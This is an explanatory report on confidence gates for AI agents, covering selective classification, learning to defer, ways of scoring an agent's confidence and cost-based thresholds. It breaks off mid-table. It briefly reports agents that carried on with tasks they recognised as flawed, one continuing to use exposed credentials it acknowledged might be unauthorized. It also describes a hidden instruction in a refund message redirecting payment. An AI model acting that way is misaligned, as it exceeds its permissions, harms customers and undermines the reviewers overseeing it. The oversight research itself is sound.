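# Confidence gates in agentic AI: sending uncertain decisions to human experts at set thresholds

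## What a confidence gate is and where the idea comes from

A confidence gate is a rule that lets an AI agent act on a decision when its confidence in that decision is high enough, and otherwise sends the decision to a human. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by acting in other software, such as by looking up records, sending messages, editing files or making payments. Sometimes the agent reaches a choice point, where it must commit to one of several actions or answers. At a gated choice point, the system gives the intended decision a confidence score, a number meant to show how likely the decision is to be right, and compares the score with a threshold that the operator set beforehand. If the score is at or above the threshold, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise, the system escalates the decision to a reviewer, who is a human expert,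 and the agent continues with the reviewer's answer.

The term "confidence gate" is recent. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) applies it to any system that acts on a prediction when confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise falls back on a safe default, such as manual review. For the agents in this report, the fallback is a person. A system that passes the uncertain step to a stronger model works in much the same way, but results for one kind of fallback may not hold for the other.

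### One pass through the gate

A hypothetical online retailer uses an agent to decide 1,000 refund claims a day. For each claim, the agent reads the customer's message, the order and the carrier's tracking record, then approves or refuses the refund. The retailer has set the confidence threshold at 0.90.

One customer writes that her coat never came. The tracking record shows a delivery but no signature. The agent proposes to refuse the refund, but the score for that refusal is 0.50, well below the threshold, so the agent doesn't yet pay or reply to the customer. It sends the claim, the records and the proposed refusal to a reviewer. The reviewer calls the depot, learns that the driver left the parcel at the wrong building, and approves the refund. The agent then resumes the task, pays the refund, writes to the customer and closes the claim.

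In the next claim, the carrier itself has reported the parcel lost. The agent proposes to approve the claim with a confidence score of 0.98, and the retailer pays it without anyone there reviewing it.

### What the score has to get right

Suppose that experienced staff decide one day's claims afresh, so that the retailer knows which of the agent's decisions were right. The claims fall into four kinds, and the retailer has tried two scoring methods, A and B, on the same decisions. (Real scores would vary within each kind; a single value apiece keeps the arithmetic visible.)

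| Kind of claim (invented figures) | Claims | Right decisions | Share right | Score, method A | Score, method B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier reports the parcel lost | 500 | 490 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Damaged item, with photograph | 250 | 225 | 90% | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Item "not as described" | 150 | 105 | 70% | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Tracking shows delivery, customer denies it | 100 | 50 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.92 |

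Without any gate the agent is right on 870 claims out of 1,000. Method A is perfectly calibrated. Calibration is agreement between scores and outcomes: of decisions scored 0.9, about 90% are right. With method A in place, each threshold gives a different division of labour between the agent and the reviewers:

| Threshold | Claims the agent decides | Coverage | Wrong decisions among them | Selective accuracy |
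|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1,000 | 100% | 130 | 87.0% |
| 0.70 | 900 | 90% | 80 | 91.1% |
| 0.90 | 750 | 75% | 35 | 95.3% |
| 0.98 | 500 | 50% | 10 | 98.0% |

Coverage is the share of decisions that the agent takes without a human, and selective accuracy is the accuracy of the decisions that pass the gate. Doku writes selective accuracy as SA(t) = E[acc(X) | c(X) ≥ t], where c(X) is the confidence score for case X, t is the threshold, and acc(X) is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. Coverage is then the probability that c(X) ≥ t. Raising the threshold improves selective accuracy but reduces coverage, and it takes more reviews to remove each error as the threshold rises. Going from 0.50 to 0.70 adds 100 reviews and removes 50 errors from the agent's decisions, or two reviews per error. Going from 0.90 to 0.98 adds 250 reviews and removes 25 errors, or ten reviews per error.

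Method B is badly calibrated. Its scores average about 0.97, but only 87% of its decisions are right. If a retailer kept the threshold at 0.90, every claim would pass and the gate would do nothing. But method B puts the four kinds of claim in the same order as method A does, so at a threshold of 0.97 the same 750 claims pass, with the same 35 errors. Scoring right decisions above wrong ones is called ranking. A gate needs good ranking, but an operator can work around poor calibration if someone has checked the scores against outcomes and adjusted the threshold.

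The reverse case is worse. A method that gave every claim a score of 0.87 would be perfectly calibrated over the day, since 87% of the decisions are right. But it would be useless for gating, because any threshold would let through either all the claims or none.

### What a gate is not

An agent that needs a person's approval for every action has no gate. Its coverage is zero, and the retailer's staff would read 1,000 claims a day, half of them about parcels that the carrier admits it lost. A gate also differs from a hard rule, which forbids an action or sends it to a human whatever the confidence score. A retailer might apply such a rule to refunds above $500, even when the score is 0.99, because a mistake on a large refund would cost more. Many systems will benefit from both, since a confidence score doesn't measure the stakes.

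### From character readers to selective classifiers

The idea began nearly seventy years ago with machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) treated the design of such a machine as a problem in statistical decision theory, giving separate weights to reading a character correctly, misreading it and declining to name it, which is called rejection. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), Chow set out the best possible rule for rejection and the general relation between error and rejection rates.

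Hellman and Raviv (1970) state the rule for two classes compactly in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*. Let p be the probability, given everything observed, that the case belongs to the first class, and let w be the larger of p and 1 − p. The rule rejects the case when w < t. Since 1 − w is the probability that the more likely answer is wrong, the rule rejects a case when its chance of error exceeds 1 − t. How much worse an error is than a rejection determines t, which is never below one half, because w never is. In the refund example, the two classes are "approve" and "refuse", and the coat claim has w = 0.50, the greatest possible uncertainty.

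Chow's rule is effectively a confidence gate, but its optimality depends on complete knowledge of the probabilities. In practice these are usually unknown, as *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out, so a designer has only estimates. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* tested the rule on remote-sensing images and found that it no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class. This might help if, for example, the refund agent's scores ran too high for refusals but not for approvals, because no single threshold would suit both.

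Later work dropped the assumption that the probabilities are known and examined what a machine could achieve from examples alone. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adopted the term "selective classification" for classification with a reject option. Their selective classifier is a pair of functions, f and g, where f gives an answer and g determines whether to accept it or reject the case. They measured such a pair by its coverage and its risk, which is the average loss on accepted cases. When every mistake counts as a loss of 1, risk is one minus selective accuracy. Hellman and Raviv's error rate is instead the share of all cases that are mistakes, so it can't be compared directly with risk. At a threshold of 0.90, the refund agent's 35 errors are 3.5% of all cases but 4.7% of accepted cases.

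El-Yaniv and Wiener also studied the strictest setting, in which the machine must never be wrong on a case it accepts. A machine can always achieve this by rejecting every case. They proved that for some kinds of classifier, including linear ones, there are data on which any learner that guarantees zero errors must do so, even if the labels are noise-free and one of the candidate classifiers is perfect. Their best strategy for avoiding all errors rejects any case on which the candidates still consistent with the training examples disagree, rather than applying a threshold to a score. Thresholds are convenient and have a long record of use, but the theory does not show that they are the best design in every setting.

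Rejecting uncertain cases turned out to work well with neural networks. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) added a rejection rule to a trained image classifier without changing the network. The rule scored each image by the largest output value, the one for the class the network picked. Some researchers object to reading these values as probabilities, but Geifman and El-Yaniv answered that rejection only requires the score to rank predictions by reliability. Their algorithm sorts labelled images by score and searches for a threshold that keeps the error rate below a chosen target with high probability. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the network alone was wrong about 6.5% of the time. With a 1% error target, the selective version answered 78.6% of the test images and was wrong on 0.92% of those.

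The same experiments show how much the error rate can depend on how well a score ranks cases. On ImageNet, a larger and harder collection, Geifman and El-Yaniv compared their simple score with one that runs the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and measures how much the output varies. When the classifier answered 60% of the images, the error was 10% with the simple score and more than 20% with the other, though the two had performed almost equally well on the CIFAR images. For all of these figures, the guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same source as the labelled ones. They ensured this for CIFAR-10 by splitting a single pool of images at random, but a retailer whose customers change their habits after Christmas can't rely on that assumption.

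*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to pose the problem. A designer can set the highest acceptable risk and maximize coverage, or set the lowest acceptable coverage and minimize risk. A retailer takes the first approach if it tolerates at most 5% wrong decisions among those the agent makes alone. It takes the second if its reviewers can handle only 250 claims a day and it must accept whatever accuracy results.

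### Who receives the rejected case

In all of this work, a rejected case leaves the system, either for a fixed penalty or within a fixed quota. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, objected that somebody usually still has to decide the case, and that this person is better at some cases than at others. They imagined a melanoma detection model that does badly on the non-pigmented form. An ordinary reject option would pass those cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them than the model, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer. In their alternative, "learning to defer", the system learns when to pass on a case by comparing its own likely loss with the human's. They also proved that the older reject option is a special case of learning to defer in which the human's expected loss is the same on every case.

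Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, state the resulting rule in a form that is easy to compare with Chow's. If all errors are equally bad and asking the expert carries no penalty, the system should defer exactly when the expert is at least as likely as the classifier to be right on the case at hand. The expert's chance of being right, which varies from case to case, replaces Chow's fixed threshold.

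For the refund agent, this can reverse a decision to escalate. The agent is right on 70% of the "not as described" claims. Suppose the reviewers don't know the products well and get only 60% right. Escalating all 150 claims would then reduce the number of correct decisions from 105 to 90 and require 150 reviews. Escalation does help with disputed deliveries, where the agent does no better than chance but a reviewer can call the depot. A gate based only on the agent's score escalates both kinds of claim.

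Mozannar and Sontag went further and trained the classifier and the deferral rule together, so that a classifier of limited capacity could concentrate on the cases where the expert is weak. An operator who puts a gate on a ready-made language model forgoes that gain, because the model was trained without reference to any particular reviewer. It is hard to tell from these papers how large the gain would be with real staff, because Madras and colleagues simulated their decision-makers, and Mozannar and Sontag used synthetic experts alongside one derived from human labels for images. Research continues, and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites recent extensions to several experts at once, experts who vary over time, and question answering with language models.

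### What changes when the classifier is an agent

When an agent makes a mistake, it may already have moved money or sent a customer a refusal, whereas a character reader's mistake leaves a wrong letter in a file. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, model the agent's situation much as Chow modelled the machine's, with a prediction, an estimate of the chance that it is right and a threshold that depends on the costs. They also point out, as the older work does not, that an agent implicitly chooses to act rather than ask each time it calls a tool, sends a response or commits a change. A classifier has one obvious place for a reject option, its output, but an agent's designer has to decide which of many actions need a gate. A gate on every look-up of an order number would soon exhaust the reviewers' patience.

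The agent's decisions also depend on one another, whereas the theory of selective classification assumes that cases are drawn independently from the same source. If the refund agent opens the wrong customer's order in its first step, every later step may make sense for that order and receive a high confidence score.

An agent also has to resume its task after the human review, whereas a character-reading machine was finished with a character once it rejected it. When an agent escalates a refund claim, it has to keep track of what it has already done, wait for minutes or perhaps over a weekend, and use the reviewer's answer in the remaining steps. The facts may also change during the wait, for example if the missing parcel turns up.

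## How the agent's confidence is measured

The refund tables start from given confidence scores, but a language model does not produce such a score by default. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a designer has to choose what to use as a measure of confidence. Different measures can give widely different scores for the same decision, and a measure that works on trivia questions may do badly when an agent is halfway through a task.

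Researchers usually measure a score's ranking with AUROC and its calibration with expected calibration error (ECE). AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right decision scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. To compute ECE, researchers sort decisions into bins by score, take the gap between average score and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of decisions in its bin. In the refund example, methods A and B both have an AUROC of 0.83, but method A has an ECE of 0 and method B about 0.10. The constant score of 0.87 also has an ECE of 0, so a low ECE alone doesn't show that a score is suitable for a gate.

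The available confidence scores differ first in what they require of the operator. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) is the source for the first four entries below.

| Source of the score | What the operator needs | Cost per decision |
|---|---|---|
| The model's stated percentage | Text output | A short extra answer |
| Token probabilities | Probabilities of the output tokens | Almost nothing beyond the run itself |
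| Agreement among samples | Text output | k runs for k samples |
| Classifier on internal states | The model's activations, and past decisions with known outcomes | Almost nothing after training |
| Separate check | A second model, or a written rule | A second run, or next to nothing for a rule |

### Asking for a percentage

The simplest score is a number the model writes on request. The system shows the model the question and its proposed answer, asks for a confidence from 0 to 100, and divides the number by 100. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) gives a typical prompt. Any model that returns text can supply this score, so operators who rent a closed model often start with it.

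Models' stated confidence tends to be too high. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, collected 15,000 confidence ratings from five small open models on trivia and mathematics questions, and 13,121 of the ratings were 90 or above. When the same models could either answer, with a penalty for mistakes, or pass, they passed on 26.8% of the questions where their stated confidence had been at least 90. The ratings also depended on the form of the request. Confidence given as a percentage had a rank correlation of only 0.13 with confidence given on a five-step verbal scale, from "certain" to "no idea". A retailer that reworded its confidence prompt would therefore have to check its threshold again.

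Recalibration can bring a model's stated confidence closer to its actual accuracy without making it better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), stated confidence had an ECE between 0.16 and 0.27, depending on the model, and a correction learned from labelled answers cut this to 0.032 or less. But its AUROC was only 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for a score taken from token probabilities. A correction that keeps the scores in the same order can't close that gap.

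A model's stated confidence appears to be more than a noisy copy of its token probabilities. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) altered a model's activations and observed how the stated number changed. They traced the number to an evaluation that forms around the answer, before the model writes any confidence, and that accounts for a substantial part of the stated number beyond what token probabilities predict. Asking a model for its confidence could therefore add information in principle. Results with agents are less encouraging. Over tasks of up to 50 steps, Lin and colleagues found that stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that uses only the step number.

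### Reading token probabilities

At each position, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If a decision comes down to one token, those probabilities give a score directly. Suppose the refund agent has to answer with a single letter: A to approve, B to refuse, C to ask the customer for a photograph. The system reads the log-probability z of each letter and converts the three into shares with a softmax:

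p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The confidence score is the largest share. T is the temperature, a number that makes the shares more even when it is above 1 and more extreme when it is below 1. In this invented case, the model puts 2% of its probability on tokens other than the three letters:

| Option | Model's probability | z | Share at T = 1 | Share at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, approve | 0.90 | −0.105 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
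| B, refuse | 0.06 | −2.813 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| C, ask for a photograph | 0.02 | −3.912 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

At T = 1 the formula rescales the three probabilities so that they add up to 1. At T = 2 it takes the square root of each before rescaling. With a threshold of 0.90, the agent approves the claim on its own at T = 1 and escalates it at T = 2. An operator chooses the T that makes the known right answers to past decisions most probable overall. Temperature never changes which option is most probable in a given case. With three or more options, it can slightly change how cases rank by confidence, because the top option's rescaled probability also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other options.

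Raw option probabilities sometimes need no correction. On simulated sales quotes, Liu and Du (2026), in *LoMASA*, measured an ECE of 0.016 for option probabilities and 0.125 for the same model's stated confidence. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), however, GPT-4.1's token probabilities were far too high, with an average confidence of 0.973 over 554 placements, of which it got 53% right. Applying the best-fitting temperature, 16.5, lowered average confidence to 0.531 but barely changed the ranking, with an AUROC of 0.64 before and 0.62 after. Asking the model for its belief ranked the placements about as well, with an AUROC of 0.65.

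Most agent actions take more than one token, and then the system has to combine several probabilities. Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026), in *ReDAct*, use three formulas, where p_i is the probability of the i-th token in an action of L tokens:

- Sequence probability: U = −Σ log p_i
- Perplexity: U = −(1/L) Σ log p_i
- Mean token entropy: U = (1/L) Σ H_i, where H_i is the entropy of the model's whole distribution at position i

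All three scores measure uncertainty, so the system escalates when U is above a limit. For an action of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the product is 0.36, which gives a sequence score of 1.02 and a perplexity score of 0.34. The standard definition of perplexity is the exponential of this second score. The sequence score penalizes long actions because every extra token lowers the product. The perplexity score removes this penalty by dividing by L, the number of tokens. Entropy also takes account of the tokens that the model did not choose, and is high when many of them were plausible.

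Two variants measure confidence from the probabilities of a single token. In the first, called P(True), the system shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and uses the probability of "true" as the score. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) asks instead whether the information so far is enough to establish the answer. That question suits a claim like the one about the missing coat, where "refuse" was plausible but the record could not establish it. The second variant, in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), starts the model's stated confidence with "0." and reads the probability of each of the ten digits that could come next. The score is the probability-weighted average, so a model that splits its probability between 0.6 and 0.9 gets a score between the two. Training the model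 for better calibration raised this score's AUROC from 0.836 to 0.877 on the kinds of question used in training.

A less obvious weakness of token probabilities is that they change with the prompt, even when the answer stays the same. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each answer fixed and changed only the text before it, using five open models and four sets of questions. The token score had an average AUROC of 0.568 when the answer followed a bare question, and 0.757 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it, which also asked the model to state its confidence. Stated confidence on the same answers had an AUROC of 0.702, between the two token scores. This probably explains some of the disagreement in the literature about whether token probability or stated confidence is the better measure. It also suggests that a gate should use the probability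 from the context in which the model made the decision, rather than pasting the answer into a cleaner prompt afterwards.

### Agreement among repeated samples

A system can also ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and count how often the answers match. If the refund agent approves a claim in seven runs out of ten, the score is 0.7. For free text, the system groups answers that mean the same thing and then computes the semantic entropy, −Σ q_k log q_k, where q_k is the share of answers in group k. The entropy is 0 when all ten answers agree and 0.61 when they split seven to three.

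Ghosh and colleagues compared agreement among ten samples with two other confidence scores on 842 questions. Agreement had the worst calibration, with an ECE of 0.070 against 0.037 for stated confidence, but it separated right answers from wrong ones much better. Its resolution, which measures how far accuracy differs between groups of answers with different scores, was twice as high. Stated confidence had a low ECE for much the same reason as the constant 0.87 in the refund example. After calibration, it stayed close to the models' overall accuracy of 28%. In nine of the ten combinations of model and question set it never rose above 0.50, so a gate with a threshold of 0.90 would have escalated everything in those nine.

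Agreement between samples cannot reveal a mistake that they all make. If the driver scanned the coat as delivered at the wrong building, ten runs over the same tracking record may all give a refusal. It also isn't always clear when two actions match. As Lin and colleagues point out, two different database queries can return the same result, and two identical calls to another program can have different effects if something has changed in between. An operator would need to define "the same action" for each kind of task. Taking ten samples at each of thirty steps would also require 300 runs for one task.

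### Classifiers on internal states

Each layer of a model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, as the model processes text. A probe is a small classifier that learns from past cases which activation patterns preceded correct decisions. It needs access to the model's internals, which rules out most rented models, but once trained it adds very little to the running cost.

*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) provides the clearest result for agents. It tested three open coding models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on tasks in a command shell, a database and Python. The main probe takes the last layer's activations at the end of each action, averages them over the task, compresses the average to 64 numbers and uses logistic regression to predict success. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 over the nine combinations of model and task. Recalibrated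 token probabilities reached only 0.45 to 0.70, sometimes below the chance level of 0.5. A classifier that used the pattern of token probabilities over the whole task came closer to the main probe and beat it in one combination, where a second probe, based on how activations shift from step to step, did best.

Those figures may overstate how well a probe would work in a gate. The main probe averages over all the actions in a task, so it scores a whole attempt, whereas a gate has to assess the next action before the agent takes it. The training and test tasks also came from the same collections, so the result doesn't show how a probe would perform when customers start making a new kind of claim.

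It is also hard to know what a probe has learned. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's sampled answers would disagree, and compared them with a classifier that was given only which words the question contained. At the earliest layer where a probe became useful, it did not beat the word-based classifier in 12 of 24 cases, including nine of the 11 on factual questions. Such a probe may have learned which topics are hard. That would still help a gate sort cases, but the retailer could do the same with a list of difficult product categories.

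### A separate check on the proposal

The last kind of score comes from a source separate from the process that made the proposal. It can be a rule in ordinary code, such as one that checks that the order exists and that the refund is no larger than the price paid. Such a rule is exact and takes little compute, but it returns yes or no rather than a degree of confidence, and it catches only mistakes that someone foresaw.

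A second agent can look for unforeseen mistakes. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 software repairs with three leading coding models of the time. A reviewing agent, built on the same model as the agent that wrote the repair, could read the code but not run the tests, and estimated the chance that the repair was correct. The average estimate was 77% against a true success rate of 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, 73% against 35% for GPT-5.2-Codex, and 61% against 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. The estimates were hardly better than chance at ranking correct repairs above incorrect ones, with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.58. Agents that saw only the task, before any attempt, ranked the cases slightly better, though with 100 tasks the difference could be luck. One plausible explanation is that a tidy-looking repair raises the reviewer's estimate.

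Kaddour and colleagues then told the reviewing agent to search for bugs before giving its estimate. This raised the cost from $0.23 to $0.52 per repair and lowered the estimates. AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64 for Claude and from 0.51 to 0.57 for Gemini, but neither increase was statistically significant. For GPT, the new prompt reduced the scores for good and bad repairs by about the same amount, and an ordinary recalibration of the old scores gave a far lower ECE (0.01 against 0.30). Agreement between different companies' models also doesn't guarantee that they are right. Before the work began, all three models predicted the same outcome on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

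### ReDAct: scoring each step of a task

Most of these comparisons score an answer or a finished piece of work. *ReDAct* (April 2026) scores individual steps as the agent works, which is what a gate has to do. It passes doubtful steps to a larger model, so its results are not direct evidence about human reviewers.

At each step, a small model writes out its reasoning and then chooses an action in a separate call. The system computes the uncertainty, U, from the tokens of the action. If U is below the limit, the agent carries out the action. Otherwise, a larger model redoes the reasoning and chooses the action instead.

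To find out where to measure uncertainty, Piatrashyn and colleagues ran the small model Qwen3-80B on 100 household tasks in a text game called ALFWorld, such as heating an object and putting it in its place. This produced 2,411 steps. GPT-5.2 labelled 1,555 of them correct and 856 incorrect, and the researchers tested how well each score told the two apart:

| Score | AUROC, action tokens | AUROC, reasoning tokens |
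|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | 0.710 | 0.596 |
| Sequence probability | 0.704 | 0.682 |
| Perplexity | 0.684 | 0.616 |

Scoring the action worked better every time, though the gap was small for sequence probability. A likely reason is that reasoning can be worded in many ways, so its token probabilities partly reflect style, while an action has to match one of the listed commands. Twelve scores that use repeated samples, alone or combined with token probabilities, had AUROCs between 0.545 and 0.671 on the same actions, so the method that needs the least computation was also the best here. The labels deserve some caution because GPT-5.2 had instructions to mark repeated and aimless steps as bad. The scores may therefore be better at detecting an agent that is going in circles than one that is making a sensible-looking mistake.

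For the main experiment, the researchers set the limit so that the small model would have asked for help five times per task on average. Deferral by perplexity gave the best results:

| | ALFWorld, 400 tasks | MiniGrid, 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B alone | 68.3% | 85.5% |
| With GPT-5.2 called at random steps | 77.0% | 93.0% |
| With GPT-5.2 called when perplexity is high | 80.8% | 95.0% |
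| GPT-5.2 alone | 78.3% | 99.0% |

On ALFWorld, the combination of the small model and GPT-5.2 did at least as well as GPT-5.2 alone, with about 15% as many calls to GPT-5.2. It cost $16.25, compared with $45.21 for GPT-5.2 alone and $9.22 for the small model alone. On MiniGrid, a maze in which the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, the combination scored four points lower than GPT-5.2 alone.

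The random row is the baseline for judging the confidence score. On ALFWorld, calling GPT-5.2 at random steps gained 8.7 points, and choosing the steps by perplexity added another 3.8, which isn't far outside the statistical error. On MiniGrid the corresponding gains were 7.5 and 2.0 points, though perplexity also needed fewer calls there (697 against 892). Most of the benefit therefore came from having a stronger model step in occasionally, regardless of when. An operator who reports only that accuracy rose after installing a gate can't tell how much of the rise is due to the score.

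On ALFWorld the agent also asked for help late. In failing episodes, the small model's uncertainty grew as it continued on a wrong course, so the score often crossed the limit some time after the mistake. A large model can still rescue a household game at that point, but a human reviewer can do less once the refund agent has paid the wrong customer. The agent also asked 3.6 questions per task, and that volume is another obstacle to replacing GPT-5.2 with a person.

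### Does an agent's confidence in a risky action mean anything?

Some practitioners doubt that an agent's own confidence score should be used at all in decisions about risky actions. *AGENTSEC07-BP02 Clear confidence indicators and manipulation warnings*, part of the security guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), distinguishes two jobs for a reviewer. In what it calls the evaluator pattern, the reviewer judges whether the agent's recommendation is correct, and a low confidence score is useful because it suggests that the recommendation may be wrong. In the gate pattern, the reviewer decides whether to permit a high-risk action that the agent proposes. (The "gate" here is the reviewer, and no confidence threshold is required.) AWS considers the agent's confidence less useful in the gate pattern, since "the agent would not have proposed the action if it thought it was wrong". It recommends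 signals from outside the agent: detection of unusual behaviour, checks against written policy, and warnings that someone may have manipulated the request.

An agent that must choose takes its best option, even when it has low confidence in that option. The best of three options can have a probability only just above one third. In the coat claim, the agent proposed a refusal with a score of 0.50. A proposal shows the reviewer that the action beat the alternatives, but not by how much or whether any of the options was good.

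Whether the remaining differences in confidence carry information depends on the score. In ReDAct's test, the small model had proposed every step, and the AUROC was still 0.71. It would have been about 0.5 if the score added nothing beyond the fact that the model had proposed the action. AWS's pessimism is close to the truth for the reviewing agents of Kaddour and colleagues. Their estimates averaged 77% for work that succeeded 22% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.51, so they would not help a reviewer.

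AWS's premise, that an agent doesn't propose what it thinks is wrong, also fails in some cases. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) gave a GPT-5.5 agent 64 computer tasks that could not be properly completed, such as recovering eleven records when only five had ever existed. The agent identified the obstacle in 54 of them, but stopped and correctly reported the reason in only 26. Not all of the other 28 show the agent acting against its own judgment, because the scoring also failed runs for faults such as giving the wrong reason. Still, an agent that recognizes a problem won't necessarily act on it. Chen and colleagues mention a more serious example from OpenAI's investigation of the 2026 Hugging Face incident, in which an agent acknowledged that using some exposed credentials might be unauthorized, but the activity continued.

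AWS's argument is stronger on permission itself. A confidence score estimates whether a decision is right given what the agent has read, which may be misleading. If a fraudster hides an instruction in a refund message telling the agent to pay a different bank account, the agent may propose the payment and score it at 0.98. The same instruction would have produced both the action and the confidence. A policy check that compares the account with the one on file doesn't depend on how the agent reads the message. So for risky actions, a low score is a reasonable ground for escalating, but a high score shouldn't exempt an action from a review it would otherwise get.

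It is unclear how well low confidence scores identify the actions a human reviewer would refuse. Most of the evidence comes from household games, mazes, quizzes and programming tasks. Liu and Du studied something closer to a business decision, using scores to help determine whether a system commits to a customer's quote, but they tested the system on simulated quotes. An operator could test the scores by having reviewers decide every action subject to the gate for a month without seeing the scores, then checking whether the actions they refused had scored lower than those they allowed.

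## How the threshold is set

The refund tables show how each threshold divides the work, but which one the retailer should use depends on what reviews and errors cost, how many errors the retailer will accept, and how many claims its reviewers can handle in a day. These considerations can lead to quite different thresholds for the same agent.

### Weighing a review against an error

Suppose a review costs the retailer $5 in staff time and a wrong decision costs it $100. If the agent is right with probability p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × $100. Escalating costs $5, as long as the reviewer always gets the answer right. Escalation is therefore cheaper when p is below 0.95. With c_l for the cost of a review and c_w for the cost of an error, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju give the general rule:

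escalate when p < 1 − c_l / c_w

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the cost of an error to the cost of a review. If an error costs four times as much as a review, the threshold is 0.75. At ten times it is 0.90, and at a hundred times it is 0.99.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that if the scores are perfectly calibrated, this threshold minimizes expected cost and no other does. A lower threshold lets through decisions whose expected error cost exceeds the price of a review. A higher one pays for reviews that cost more than the errors they prevent. (The threshold is unique only if scores can fall anywhere near it. Method A in the refund example gives just four different scores, so any threshold above 0.90 and up to 0.98 escalates the same claims.)

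The rule charges an escalated case only for the review, which amounts to assuming that reviewers make no mistakes. If a reviewer is right with probability h, escalating costs c_l + (1 − h) × c_w, and the comparison with acting gives:

escalate when p < h − c_l / c_w

With h = 0.97, the retailer's threshold drops from 0.95 to 0.92. If reviews were free, the retailer would escalate whenever the reviewer was more likely to be right than the agent, which is essentially Mozannar and Sontag's rule. The retailer has to find h by checking reviewers' answers, and h may differ between kinds of claim.

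The daily cost of the 1,000 refund claims under method A shows how much the choice matters:

| Threshold | Reviews | Daily cost, reviewers always right | Daily cost, reviewers right 97% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | $13,000 | $13,000 |
| 0.70 | 100 | $8,500 | $8,800 |
| 0.90 | 250 | $4,750 | $5,500 |
| 0.92 or 0.95 | 500 | $3,500 | $5,000 |
| No gate, every claim reviewed | 1,000 | $5,000 | $8,000 |

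With realistic reviewers, raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.92 doubles the number of reviews and saves only $500. Costs usually change little near the best threshold, because acting and asking a reviewer cost about the same for decisions close to it. A retailer loses far more by setting the threshold at 0.70 than by missing the ideal value by a few hundredths.

Overconfidence lowers the effective threshold even when the setting stays the same. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's second theorem covers scores that are off by a fixed amount μ, so that the score is p + μ. A threshold of τ then works like one of τ − μ, and expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction. If the refund agent's scores run 0.04 too high, a threshold of 0.92 works like one of 0.88. The claims for damaged items, on which the agent is right 90% of the time, now score 0.94 and pass without review. The retailer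 loses 250 useful reviews a day, and its daily cost rises from $5,000 to $5,500.

Adding 0.04 to the threshold would correct the bias only if it were the same across tasks, which it rarely is. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, measured open models on eight collections of extraction, question-answering and classification tasks. Their average confidence stayed between 74% and 97%, while their error rates ranged from 3% to 80%, and they were most overconfident on the tasks they got wrong most often. A single correction would be too large for some of these tasks and far too small for others.

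The $100 cost of an error is probably the least certain number in the retailer's calculation. A wrongly refused customer may not mind or may never come back, and the retailer won't see the lost orders. If an error costs $50, the threshold with 97% accurate reviewers is 0.87, and if it costs $200, the threshold is 0.945. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju treat both costs as known and fixed but acknowledge that in practice either may be uncertain or depend on the case.

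### Aiming for an error rate

An operator who can't estimate what an error would cost can instead set a maximum error rate for the decisions the agent makes itself, and look for a threshold that meets it on past cases. Liu and Du did this for LoMASA, their sales assistant for business quotes. After each change to a quote, a language model decides whether to commit to it (fully, with conditions, or not yet) and whether to involve a manager. For each of these two decisions, Liu and Du chose the lowest threshold at which no more than 10% of accepted decisions were wrong on 300 simulated validation episodes.

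The resulting thresholds were 0.739 for the first question and 0.619 for the second. A designer choosing a round number would probably have set both higher. If the model's confidence is below the threshold on either question, a second model reconsiders the decision. If the second model's confidence is below 0.997, the decision goes to the salesperson. Hard rules override both models and send any quote with a margin below 5% or a discount above 8% to the manager.

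On 1,512 test decisions, the outcome was:

| Where the decision went | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| To the manager, under a hard rule | 643 | 42.5% |
| To the salesperson, because confidence was low | 295 | 19.5% |
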